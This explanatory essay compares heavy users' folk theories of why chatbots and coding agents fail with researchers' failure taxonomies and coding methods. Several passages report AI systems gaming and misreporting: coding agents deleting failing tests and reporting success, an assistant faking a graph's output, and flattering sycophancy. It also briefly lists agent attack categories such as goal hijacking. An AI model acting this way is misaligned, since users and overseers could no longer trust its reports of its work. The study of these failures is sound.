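# Folk theories of AI failure among heavy users, compared with research taxonomies

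## What is a folk theory of AI failure, and who is a heavy user?

A folk theory of AI failure is an informal explanation of why an AI system went wrong, which a person uses to interpret the failure and decide what to do about it. People who use chatbots and coding assistants for many hours a week collect many of these explanations. Some believe the company has "nerfed" the model, meaning quietly made it weaker. Others believe the model forgets things in long chats, or that it lies about having finished a task. Researchers and engineers use failure taxonomies instead, sorting the failures they observe in the same systems into defined categories by stated rules.

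A programmer and a coding assistant agree on one date format for a project, but the assistant later writes code that uses another. The programmer complains that "it forgot what we decided an hour ago". The symptom is the contradiction between the new code and the earlier decision, which anyone with the transcript can check. The supposed cause, implied by "forgot", is that the system held the decision in memory and then lost it. The remedy might be to open a new chat and paste in a summary of everything agreed so far.

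The programmer can be right about the symptom but wrong about the cause, because the chat window shows the output and very little of what produced it. The remedy may work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, so its success does not prove the explanation. It therefore helps to judge the symptom and the cause separately.

### Folk theory and mental model

The anthropologist Willett Kempton gave an early definition of the term in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986). "Folk" meant that a social group shares the theory and that people acquire it from everyday experience or from one another. "Theory" meant that it uses abstractions, which apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted folk theories with institutionalised theories, which specialists acquire from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

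*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, not the speaker's sophistication. A machine-learning engineer who says that the model is "being lazy today" is also using a folk theory.

A mental model is a person's working picture of a system, which they use to predict what it will do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea to cognitive psychology and complain that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "folk theory". *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), for instance, refers to "simplified mental models or folk theories". DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, distinguished the two. They defined a mental model as a functional blueprint of how someone thinks a system works,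 and a folk theory as a less formal, less mechanistic understanding that includes guiding beliefs about the whole system.

The confusion matters most when someone measures what users believe. Interviews capture the explanations people can put into words, while prediction tests, in which people forecast what the system will do next, can pick up expectations they have never voiced. Sanchez and colleagues point out that these methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

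### Why a wrong theory can still work

Kempton chose thermostats because many people adjust them every day but hardly anyone studies them at school. Interviews with Michigan residents revealed two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. Heating engineers consider this simplified but essentially correct. In the valve theory, the dial controls the rate at which heat flows, like a tap or a gas pedal, so a higher setting should warm the house faster, but the furnace actually runs at a constant rate. Kempton estimated from a handful of interviews and two other small studies that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. One interviewee, a well-educated man called Bill, described himself as ignorant about thermostats but then explained a complete valve theory, including rules for operating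 them.

The evidence that these theories drive behaviour is weaker. Automatic recorders had logged thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey houses over two years, and Kempton compared two of them. In one, the residents moved the dial around the times they would get up, eat or go to bed. In the other, somebody moved it almost every waking hour, which Kempton attributed to a valve theory. But Kempton had not interviewed either household, and conceded that a family quarrel about the right temperature could have produced the same record.

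The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works, but much of the advice that follows from it is good. According to the theory, people should turn up the heat when it is colder outside, and in many houses the draughtier rooms do need it. Someone who comes in from the cold should also set the dial high for a while. This doesn't bring the air to the normal temperature any sooner, but the extra warmth makes up for cold clothes and cold walls, so the person feels comfortable earlier. The theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One informant's husband, reasoning from the more accurate feedback theory, concluded the opposite because he thought reheating the house in the morning would use more fuel than the night had saved.

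A theory can therefore guide action well if it connects the right actions with the right results in the situations its holder usually meets, but it misleads outside them. Believers in the valve theory adjust the dial more than they need to and waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down. They are also hard to convert, because they have to give up their theory before they can accept the engineers' account, while people with the feedback theory can reach it by adding details such as heat loss. Three people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of the valve theory.

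Starting a new chat with a short summary would likewise be sensible for the programmer if the system had run out of memory, if earlier mistakes in the conversation were influencing later answers, or if the model handled short texts better than long ones. The programmer cannot tell from the remedy which of these is true.

Some wrong theories never produce a visible failure, so nothing prompts the user to revise them. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files named in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software leaves out. The programmer may send sensitive data to an outside company without noticing.

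### From thermostats to social media feeds

Researchers in human-computer interaction took up the idea of folk theories to study social media feeds, whose workings companies keep secret. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5% did not know that an algorithm filtered their News Feed. These users thought they missed posts because they scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely. Participants also often blamed friends for deciding to exclude them. Most of those who did know about the algorithm had worked it out by noticing that they saw far more from some friends than from others.

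*First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), a follow-up by Eslami's group, identified ten folk theories of how the feed chose its posts. The researchers gave participants an interface with "seams", visible hints about what the automation is doing, and found that people with these hints could develop theories quickly and made plans that depended on them. Quartz described the ten theories in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. They ranged from the idea that the feed favours people you interact with often to the idea that Facebook is all-seeing and ultimately unknowable. When asked how they would take control of their feeds, participants drew on only two of the ten: that interacting with a person brings more of their posts, and that settings such as "hide" work like a control panel. Eight people could think of nothing to do. Believing that posts appear at random may well satisfy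 a user as an explanation, but it doesn't suggest a way to change the feed.

Some folk theories are about things that have not happened. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, analysed 102,827 tweets from the backlash. In the hand-coded subset, 23.1% of tweets expressed a theory of the algorithm. About three in ten of those theories were operational, meaning they named a criterion the algorithm would use to select tweets, such as popularity. The rest were abstract, and treated the algorithm as an outside force that would somehow change the timeline. Users with operational theories tended to make more specific complaints.

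The distinction also applies to AI systems. "They nerfed it" is close to an abstract theory, while "it loses the beginning of a long chat" is an operational one, which a researcher can test much more easily.

In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) ran three surveys, of 3,375, 1,547 and 1,597 people, about the metaphors people use for Facebook's feed and for Twitter. The metaphors fell into four groups: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box. Such metaphors show whether a user starts from trust or suspicion, but they reveal little about how a system works.

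The best evidence in this line of work on where folk theories come from is 28 interviews by DeVito and colleagues. Nearly all participants (89%) drew on what they saw on the platform, and half combined this with news articles or advice from friends. Most theories were open to revision. The researchers coded 28.6% as rigid, and the people who held these tended to trust their own observation of the platform over outside information. That is only eight people, most likely students, so it is weak evidence that extensive first-hand experience could make a theory firmer without making it more accurate.

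Unlike social media feeds, chatbots answer in the first person, and participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) attributed intentions and social motives to the model itself.

### What stands behind the chat window

A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determines how it turns input text into output text. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary conversation does not change them. Correcting a chatbot ten times only adds ten corrections to the text of that conversation, although the company may later train a new version on such conversations.

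A model's apparent memory within a chat comes from the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. For each reply, the model works from one long text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of any files or search results. If the conversation outgrows the window, the surrounding software has to cut or summarise the older parts, and may not show the user what it removed.

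That software belongs to the harness, which is the instructions, tools, memory handling and default settings that turn a model into a product. A memory feature, for example, is usually part of the harness. It saves notes about a user and inserts them into later conversations. Two products that run on the same model can therefore behave quite differently, and a user may mistake a change in the harness for a change in the model.

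Chance also plays a part. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software normally picks one at random, favoring likelier ones. The same request can therefore succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model fails at a kind of task one time in ten, independently each time. If 1,000 people each give it five such tasks in a day, about 80 of them will see it fail at least twice. Those 80 people have some reason to suspect that the model has changed since yesterday, even though it hasn't.

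They could also be right, because companies do change products while people are using them. A company can put a new model behind the same product name, edit the hidden instructions or alter a default setting, and it does not always announce the change. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) describes the problem on social media through an imagined Facebook user whose theory works for a month and then fails because the company has changed something. Platforms give few cues about whether something has changed or what. DeVito does not distinguish real changes from imagined ones, because users act on what they perceive. That is reasonable in a study of how people adapt, but anyone who wants to know whether a model really got worse has to make the distinction.

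The model's weights never held the decision about the date format, so they could not have lost it. The harness may have dropped the decision from the context window, the model may have contradicted it while it was still there, or the programmer may have made it in a different chat. All three look the same from the chat window.

### Who counts as a heavy user

Researchers have no agreed threshold for heavy use. The older studies of feeds mostly concern ordinary users. DeVito and colleagues measured use on a scale from 1 (weekly or less) to 6 (several times an hour), and their participants averaged 2.1. They took this as reassurance that "power users", who might work from expert knowledge instead of folk theories, had not biased the sample. But if "folk" describes the kind of explanation, power users have folk theories too, and these interviews provide little evidence about them.

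Anthropic reported in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, half of a normal working week. This average covers only one coding tool and does not show how the hours vary between users.

Hours are also an imperfect guide to experience. In a typical Claude Code session, the person and the agent go back and forth about four times, and each prompt sets off around ten actions, so users don't spend all their time with the tool watching what it does. Hours don't amount to expertise either. Anthropic rates expertise task by task, so a senior engineer who asks a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner at Rust.

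For studying folk theories, it is better to define a heavy user as someone who uses AI systems often enough to see the same failures repeatedly and to test explanations of them. This includes the programmer, but also a novelist who drafts with a chatbot every morning and a person who talks to an AI companion every night. The definition doesn't require their explanations to be good. Seeing failures repeatedly does seem to affect how people interpret them. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* summarises research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro as showing that people with a computer-science background or heavy experience of language models read a nonsensical answer as an error and carry on, while novices tend to see the model as acting on its own and find it uncanny.

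## What do heavy users think goes wrong, and why?

Users' explanations of AI failures usually circulate as short phrases. "They nerfed it" names a symptom and a culprit, and "start a new chat" is a remedy that implies a cause. The table lists ten common theories. Some contradict each other, and the same person may hold several.

| What users say | Symptom | Supposed cause | Habit it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
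| "They nerfed it" | The model fails at tasks it handled last month | The company has weakened it to save money | Rerunning old prompts to compare, switching to a rival, cancelling the plan |
| "The chat is too long" | Answers drift from the goal or contradict earlier decisions | A long conversation wears the model out or fills its memory | Starting a new chat with a summary, splitting up the task |
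| "It's being lazy" | Answers are too short or skip parts of the request | The model avoids effort | Demanding the complete answer, sometimes rudely |
| "They lobotomized it" | The model refuses requests or gives bland answers | Safety training has damaged its abilities | Rewording the request, moving to a less restricted model |
| "It says what you want to hear" | The model praises weak work and agrees with mistakes | It wants to please users or keep them talking | Asking for criticism, or for facts without flattery |
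| "It says it's done when it isn't" | The model reports success, but the work is missing, broken or fake | The model lies or cheats | Running the code and reading the changes before accepting them |
| "You prompted it wrong" | The answer is vague or misses the point | The user's request was unclear or incomplete | Rephrasing, adding detail, giving the model a role to play |
| "It learns from my corrections" | The model apologises and changes its answer | It has taken in the lesson | Explaining each mistake to it, rating its answers |
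| "It couldn't find the answer" | The model invents a source or a fact | It searched its database, found nothing and filled the gap | Looking the answer up with a search engine |
| "It's only predicting words" | A fluent answer turns out to be wrong | The model picks likely words without checking them | Treating every answer as a guess until something else confirms it |

Researchers have recorded both users' complaints and their habits for the theories about long chats, prompts and searching. For the claims that a model is nerfed, lazy or lobotomized, they have mainly recorded complaints, so the table lists the habits that would most naturally follow from those claims.

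### Whose beliefs these are

Researchers have mostly asked students these questions, and have seldom chosen people for heavy use. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) came closest in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. In 2025, they held hour-long interviews with 36 graduate students, whom they describe as habitual users. All but one used language models, 32 for writing and 27 for programming, but the researchers recorded tasks, not hours of use. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, researchers recruited 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a language model at least five times in the past month. Sixteen used one daily, though they may not have used it much each day.

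The contrast between experienced users and novices comes from Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*. They interviewed 20 people who had just used ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, and seen it give nonsensical answers. The participants who took the nonsense for an error had either a computer-science background or consistent previous use, so the finding does not isolate the effect of heavy use.

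The remaining groups are less informative about heavy users. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer-engineering students three open questions. The students used language models in their courses, but the researchers did not measure how much. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, chose 20 students because they were new to Copilot, the Microsoft assistant they were about to try in a web browser. Two of them listed only Siri as previous experience. The study therefore recorded the beliefs people bring to a new tool, before long experience with it could change them.

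Forum posts are probably a better way to find heavy users, because anyone who complains about hitting a coding agent's usage limit must use it enough to get there. But a post reveals little about its author, and satisfied users have less reason to write one.

### Blaming the company

Complaints that an assistant "got dumber" have followed almost every widely used language model, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The paper tests these complaints against votes on unchanged models. The "nerfed" theory adds that the company had a motive for making the model worse. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases Reddit posts about new releases. Around the release of Claude 4, one poster accused Anthropic of having "nerfed the context length by a large margin" for paying customers. Another thought the company was restricting its Pro plan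 to promote the more expensive Max plan. A third found that the model struggled with basic instructions it used to follow.

"Nerfed" can mean a shorter context window, a lower usage limit or a weaker model. Each would feel like a worse product, but a user would need different evidence to establish each one. Some versions of the theory that a model has been nerfed are quite technical. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of risks that Reddit users report, includes a category for degradation from quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely.

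People who call a model "lobotomized" also blame the company, but for caution rather than cost-cutting. They think that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, has damaged its abilities in general. A related theory is that the model can still answer but the company won't let it. One of Seymour and colleagues' participants thought Copilot had an unfavourable view of someone in the news but was "not allowed to give his own opinion, so he just sneaks in an article". If the company is only restricting the model, clever wording might get an answer out of it, but if the model is damaged, the user has little choice but to switch to another.

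Participants in the Copilot study also wondered whether websites had paid for their links to appear, as they do on search engines. The idea that Microsoft would favour its own pages bothered them less, and one participant called it "basic business".

How readily users blame the company also depends on the failure. In each of the 11 scenarios in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one and said who was responsible for any manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot made up academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Participants may have seen the false licence as something a person designed and the invented references as more of a malfunction. If a participant saw nothing manipulative in either reply, the interviewers explained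 the relevant kind of manipulation before continuing, which steered the discussion to some extent.

### Giving the model a character

Users who call a model "lazy" blame its character rather than the company. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the symptoms as giving a shorter or less detailed answer than the user requested, or ignoring parts of a request with several instructions. A lazy colleague might respond to pressure, and people put pressure on chatbots too. One of Viana and colleagues' participants wanted a recipe that used only the ingredients at home. After the chatbot added extra groceries three times in a row, the participant wrote more specific requests and was sometimes rude.

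Users who believe a chatbot says what they want to hear may attribute this to politeness or to a business motive. One student told Shoufan and Esmaeil that the model will adopt a user's wrong solution because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". A participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* thought a chatbot was "echoing your view so you stay engaged". Some participants who noticed flattery didn't mind it, and one described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Others planned to ask in advance for only the facts. Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised exaggerated praise as manipulative, so many people may encounter it without forming any theory about it.

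Some users of coding agents hold a harsher view, that the model lies about its work. One of the paraphrased Reddit posts describes an assistant that kept removing failing tests (small programs that check whether code works) and saying the failures were unrelated to its own changes. Another poster complained that "Claude does whatever it wants and then asks to forgive it." A doctoral student in the study by Viana and colleagues had a graph that stayed the same whatever data went into it, and eventually found that the AI had inserted a function that "generated what it knew I wanted to like see". In this explanation, the AI both fakes the work and tries to please the user. Because of this and another failure, the student went back to trying Google Scholar and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, first and used the chatbot only as a last resort.

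People sometimes keep using a chatbot after discovering that it gave a false answer. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 220 people with interviews about misleading ChatGPT output. Users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information, but trusted the technology more when they saw advantages in using it.

When ChatGPT produced nonsense, Rapp and colleagues' participants stopped seeing it as a soothing, polite presence and began to see it as an unfamiliar "alien", or as a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind. Lying and laziness, unlike nonsense, have familiar human motives, which may be part of why they appeal to users as explanations.

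It is hard to know how literally people mean any of this. Of Viana and colleagues' 36 participants, 28 described the model as a tool, 25 described it as something human-like, and 20 switched between the two views. The participant with the recipe called the chatbot "just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities", but also referred to it as "he", thanked it and felt bad about being rude. Views were also mixed in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, where some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them, others insisted it only predicted text, and a third group said it had no inner states but still described its replies in terms of care or disappointment. Someone who writes that a coding agent "lied" may be making a claim about its intentions, or may just want a short word for a false report.

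### Explaining the machinery

Other theories concern how the system produces an answer. Li and colleagues found that laypeople had ideas about where chatbots get their knowledge, how they use it, what they are like, and what to expect of them. People formed these ideas by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects.

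The most common theory among Seymour and colleagues' participants was that Copilot ran a web search and summarised the results. Messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", displayed while they waited, encouraged this belief. Participants broadly agreed that Copilot chose its information by popularity, which some took to mean the top search results, others the most visited pages, and others the statements that appeared most often across its sources. Many also expected the same question to get the same answer in future unless the sources changed.

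Several of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students explained hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported, by saying that a model makes up what it can't find in its database. Students blamed the training data in twenty comments, half of which mentioned gaps in it. One student thought that people repeat false statements until ChatGPT starts to believe them. But the most common explanations concerned the way models generate text, and in over 40% of those comments, students said that a model predicts likely words. Others thought that it had to answer whether it knew or not. "I've never seen GPT tell me that they don't have an answer," one wrote.

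These written answers may be more polished than the theories students use from day to day. Someone can write that a model predicts words and still react to its next mistake as if it had searched badly. The questionnaire was online, and one student mentioned doing some research before replying. Five others said they didn't know why hallucinations happen, and nine more gave an explanation but were unsure of it.

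The theory most clearly linked to experience is that models lose context in long chats. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), 10 of 16 participants, especially the experienced ones, named loss of context as the main way conversations fail. One said that the chatbot "really just forgets what the initial goal of this whole conversation was". Their remedies were to start a new chat, to break the work into smaller tasks and guide the model through them, or to put much more detail into the first prompt. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students likewise suggested that long conversations affect a model's "memory retention" and so lead to hallucinations. "Forgetting" and "wearing out" describe the same symptom, but a reminder should be enough to fix the first, while the second requires a new chat.

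There is less direct evidence that users believe a chatbot learns from their corrections. One of Seymour and colleagues' participants thought that Copilot could "self-teach", but from other people's ratings of its answers. Others complained that it didn't know them as well as TikTok did, because they had to type in everything about themselves. Shoufan and Esmaeil suggest that when a model apologises and adjusts its answer, students may think they have guided it to the truth, but this is the researchers' interpretation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and found that apologies from ChatGPT predicted greater use the following week better than any kind of task did. However, students may like an apology without believing that it will prevent the next mistake.

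### Blaming the prompt

Users often blame themselves. When Copilot failed to return what they wanted, Seymour and colleagues' participants frequently concluded that they should have written a better or more specific prompt. In the flattery scenario of *The Siren Song of LLMs*, six participants blamed the user, and one thought people "just blindly trust" the model.

Almost every participant in the Copilot study had a strategy for writing better prompts, but the strategies conflicted, and each rested on a different idea of how the system works. Some participants believed that a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer, so they described everything they could. Others thought that details get lost in a long prompt, so they split the task across several short prompts. Some wrote as they would to another person because they expected the system to respond like one.

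Rephrasing is also the most common response to bad answers in Viana and colleagues' interviews. Of the 36 graduate students, 32 said they reworded their prompts until the answer improved, 31 checked answers elsewhere, eight gave the model a persona, and five broke their input into chunks. Because these are self-reports, the counts show which habits the students remembered or thought worth mentioning, not how often they used them.

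The theory that failures come from bad prompts is unusually hard for its holder to disprove. If a new wording works, the user can blame the old one, and if it doesn't, a better one may still exist. The user therefore has no obvious point at which to stop rewriting and conclude that the model can't do the task. Users who blame the company can at least look for an announcement or compare experiences with other customers.

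### How a theory forms and spreads

A typical theory begins with a surprising failure. For example, a programmer finds that an agent has deleted a failing test and reported that everything passes. The programmer describes this on a forum, and others reply with similar stories. Someone says that the agent "cheats", which makes the next case easier to recognise. Someone else recommends an instruction that forbids the agent to touch the tests. Later readers can copy the instruction and pick up the theory with it, without having seen the original failure.

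This sequence is a reconstruction, and the evidence for its stages comes from different settings. Viana and colleagues describe the private part as a cycle in which a failure reveals a risk, the user finds a workaround, and the user then accepts the remaining risk for some reason, such as the time saved, until something else goes wrong. The user's picture of the model develops with each round.

Users also learn remedies from other people. Participants in Seymour and colleagues' study had learned to write prompts mainly by trial and error, but also from friends and social media. None mentioned guidance from the company behind a chatbot. One had repeatedly searched online for prompts and picked up the tip of telling ChatGPT to "assume you're an expert" before it reads a paper. This tip implies that the model can do better work than it does by default, but only when asked to act as an expert.

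Group discussion can make an interpretation feel more certain. *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (2026) examines Chinese online communities whose members ask chatbots to tell their fortunes, then post and discuss the results. An individual's interpretation becomes more convincing when others endorse it. One user asked, half joking, why ChatGPT had refused to tell a fortune and offered "believe in yourself" advice instead, and others joined in. Fortune-telling differs greatly from debugging, but a thread about a "nerfed" model could have a similar effect, since it attracts people who have noticed the same thing.

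The best evidence that a message can change beliefs about chatbots is an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion version believed more strongly than the others that models have capacities such as forming intentions and remembering things. A second study with 604 people found the same effect. Several of the theories in the table, including that a model lies and that it forgets, are based on beliefs about intention and memory. But the participants watched informational videos rather than reading forum threads, and they had not just experienced a failure that needed explaining.

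*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracked posts in a large Reddit forum. The share that discussed how language models represent knowledge fell from 3.3% to 1.3%, while the share containing "dumb" or a similar word barely changed, from 1.1% to 1.0%. Users may have felt less need to discuss the causes of failures once they had a label for them or had settled on an explanation, or the forum may have attracted newcomers less interested in the technology.

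Programmers passed theories around long before they had coding agents. *Folklore in Software Engineering* (2026) discusses beliefs such as the legend of the "10x developer", who is supposedly ten times as productive as colleagues. Several of these beliefs have persisted despite challenges, perhaps because they suit the culture or match personal experience. There is little direct evidence on whether programmers pick them up from mentors, documentation or coworkers.

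## How do researchers classify AI failures, and how can a user's theory be compared with their categories?

The programmer whose assistant switched date formats was explaining a single failure and used a familiar word, "forgot". Researchers who build a failure taxonomy start with hundreds of failures, and much of their work is getting several people to use the same word for the same kind of failure.

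### How to build a taxonomy

Researchers first collect cases, usually bug reports or traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI system did. They then do open coding, which means reading each case and describing what went wrong without a preset list of categories. They merge descriptions that overlap, so "ignored the word limit" and "used the wrong file type" may become "disobeyed the instructions", and they split vague ones such as "bad answer". Next, they write boundary rules for doubtful cases. For example, if an agent ignores an instruction that has dropped out of its context window, they need a rule for whether this counts as disobedience or lost history. Finally, two or more people sort the same cases separately, and if they agree too little, the rules need revising.

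In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task. They studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. After open coding and several rounds of merging, splitting and testing for agreement, they arrived at the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes.

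The cases researchers choose limit the categories they can find. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines faults in software that uses MCP, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The researchers started with 13,555 GitHub code repositories and kept 279 after removing unpopular projects, tutorials and other unsuitable ones. These contained 9,742 closed issues, which are reports or requests that the developers had dealt with. Removing issues in other languages, feature requests, questions and some doubtful cases left 3,282 bug reports. The researchers used clustering to find the 407 that concerned the protocol itself, then labelled those by hand and arrived at five categories of fault. Practitioners who answered a follow-up survey confirmed that all five occur in practice.

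Each filter is reasonable, but together they exclude many faults. A fault could not contribute to the taxonomy if it appeared only in an obscure project, if the developers never closed the report, or if the person who encountered it tried again without reporting it.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between coders is misleading because people who guess will sometimes pick the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

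κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 complaints into five categories and give 70 of them the same label. Each coder puts 60 complaints under "forgets" and 10 under each of the other four categories. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have chosen "forgets" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the complaints and each of the other categories for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 40%. Kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, is therefore (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5.

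Cemri and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.88, but on only 15 traces and after the coders had refined the definitions together over rounds of discussion. Someone who had only the written definitions might apply them less consistently. Taraghi and colleagues report 0.75 on 40 issues for the easier task of separating bug reports from feature requests, questions and everything else. They included an "other" class so that coders didn't have to force issues into categories that didn't fit. Kappa measures only consistency, so two coders who share a mistaken idea of why models fail can still agree perfectly.

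### What researchers sort failures by

Governance frameworks start from the qualities a system should have, so they classify a failure by the quality that was lacking. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for organisations, gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable: it does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so
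- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or recovers from them
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their information
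- fair, with harmful bias managed

The characteristics overlap by design. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, and relates accountability and transparency to all of them. If a company quietly weakened a model, users could complain about both reliability and transparency. The list can also change for political reasons. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is being rewritten, and in a July 2025 plan the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

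MAST is much closer to the events a user might see. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each group under an earlier version of MAST.

| Group | Failure modes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing conversation history, not knowing when to stop | 41.77% |
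| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, derailing from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning | 36.94% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, checking incorrectly | 21.30% |

Most of these categories describe behaviour, so a coder can often assign them from the trace alone. They are less informative about causes, and Cemri and colleagues warn that behaviour that looks similar can have different root causes.

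*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys published research and sorts it by kind of reasoning and kind of failure. Embodied reasoning depends on interaction with the physical world, informal reasoning covers intuitive and social judgement, and formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and code. Among the kinds of failure, fundamental failures come from the way language models are built and trained, and affect many tasks, while application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain. A robustness issue occurs when a model seems to manage a task but fails after a minor change to it.

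A failure can belong to more than one cell of the grid. For example, Song and colleagues describe cognitive biases as fundamental failures that also appear as robustness issues. Many of the studies they cite tested models such as GPT-4, which newer systems have long since surpassed, so the grid is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often current models fail.

Safety researchers use categories based on what training rewards or on what a model leads people to believe. In reward hacking, a model scores well on whatever its trainers or testers measure without doing what they wanted. Deception means causing someone to believe something false, and stricter definitions require that doing so serve some goal of the system. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

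These categories are hard to apply for a user who sees only the chat. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that everything passes, a researcher might call the deletion reward hacking and the report deception. If the agent never ran the tests and just produced the sentence that usually ends such a task, "hallucination" might fit better. The user reads the same message in both cases. A researcher could check a trace to see whether the agent deleted or ran anything, but would also need evidence about the model's goals, perhaps from its behaviour in other situations, to establish deception in the strict sense.

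Security teams focus mainly on what an attacker could do. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes how the company's red team, which attacks the company's own systems, catalogued failures from its tests, asked colleagues across the company to vet them, and interviewed outside practitioners. The team separated security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separated failures unique to agents from existing ones, such as hallucinations, that matter more when a system can act.

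Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a year of attacks on deployed agents confirmed some of the team's predictions and disproved others. It adds seven categories: agentic supply chain compromise, goal hijacking, inter-agent trust escalation, visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, session context contamination, plugin abuse, and disclosure of an agent's capabilities or architecture. Each describes an attack or something that would help an attacker. An agent that strays from its task without outside interference would need a different category.

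### Lists by people who run or use the systems

A team with an AI product can do a quicker version of the same work on its own logs. Someone reads a sample of conversations, notes what went wrong in each, groups similar notes and counts how many fall in each group. The team is deciding what to fix next, so it can stop once it has found the largest problems, and it may not have a second person classify the same conversations.

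*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes several lists of failures that practitioners have drawn from deployment experience. Latitude's list has six modes: partial completion, hallucinated completion, action misapplication, context overflow, reasoning-action disconnect and infinite loops. Pazi's list is more operational and includes failed scheduled jobs, failed tools, corrupted prompts and two kinds of timeout.

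Latitude's failure modes closely resemble users' complaints. "Hallucinated completion" is close to "it says it's done when it isn't", and "context overflow" is a technical version of "the chat is too long". But hallucinated completion is a symptom and context overflow is a cause, so the same incident could fit both categories. For example, an agent might report work it hadn't done because the real instructions were no longer in its context window.

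*A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) tries to give ordinary users their own taxonomy of AI errors. Beyer had no experience with AI before using Claude, Anthropic's model, to organise evidence and arguments for several related lawsuits. When the same kind of mistake kept recurring, Beyer asked Claude what type of mistake it was and worked out a name with it. Over more than 660 hours and 80 sessions, this process produced a taxonomy that now has 22 patterns. Beyer assigns them to five types of cause: training artifacts, architectural limits, the context of a long interaction, tensions between design goals, and emergent effects that appear only under particular conditions.

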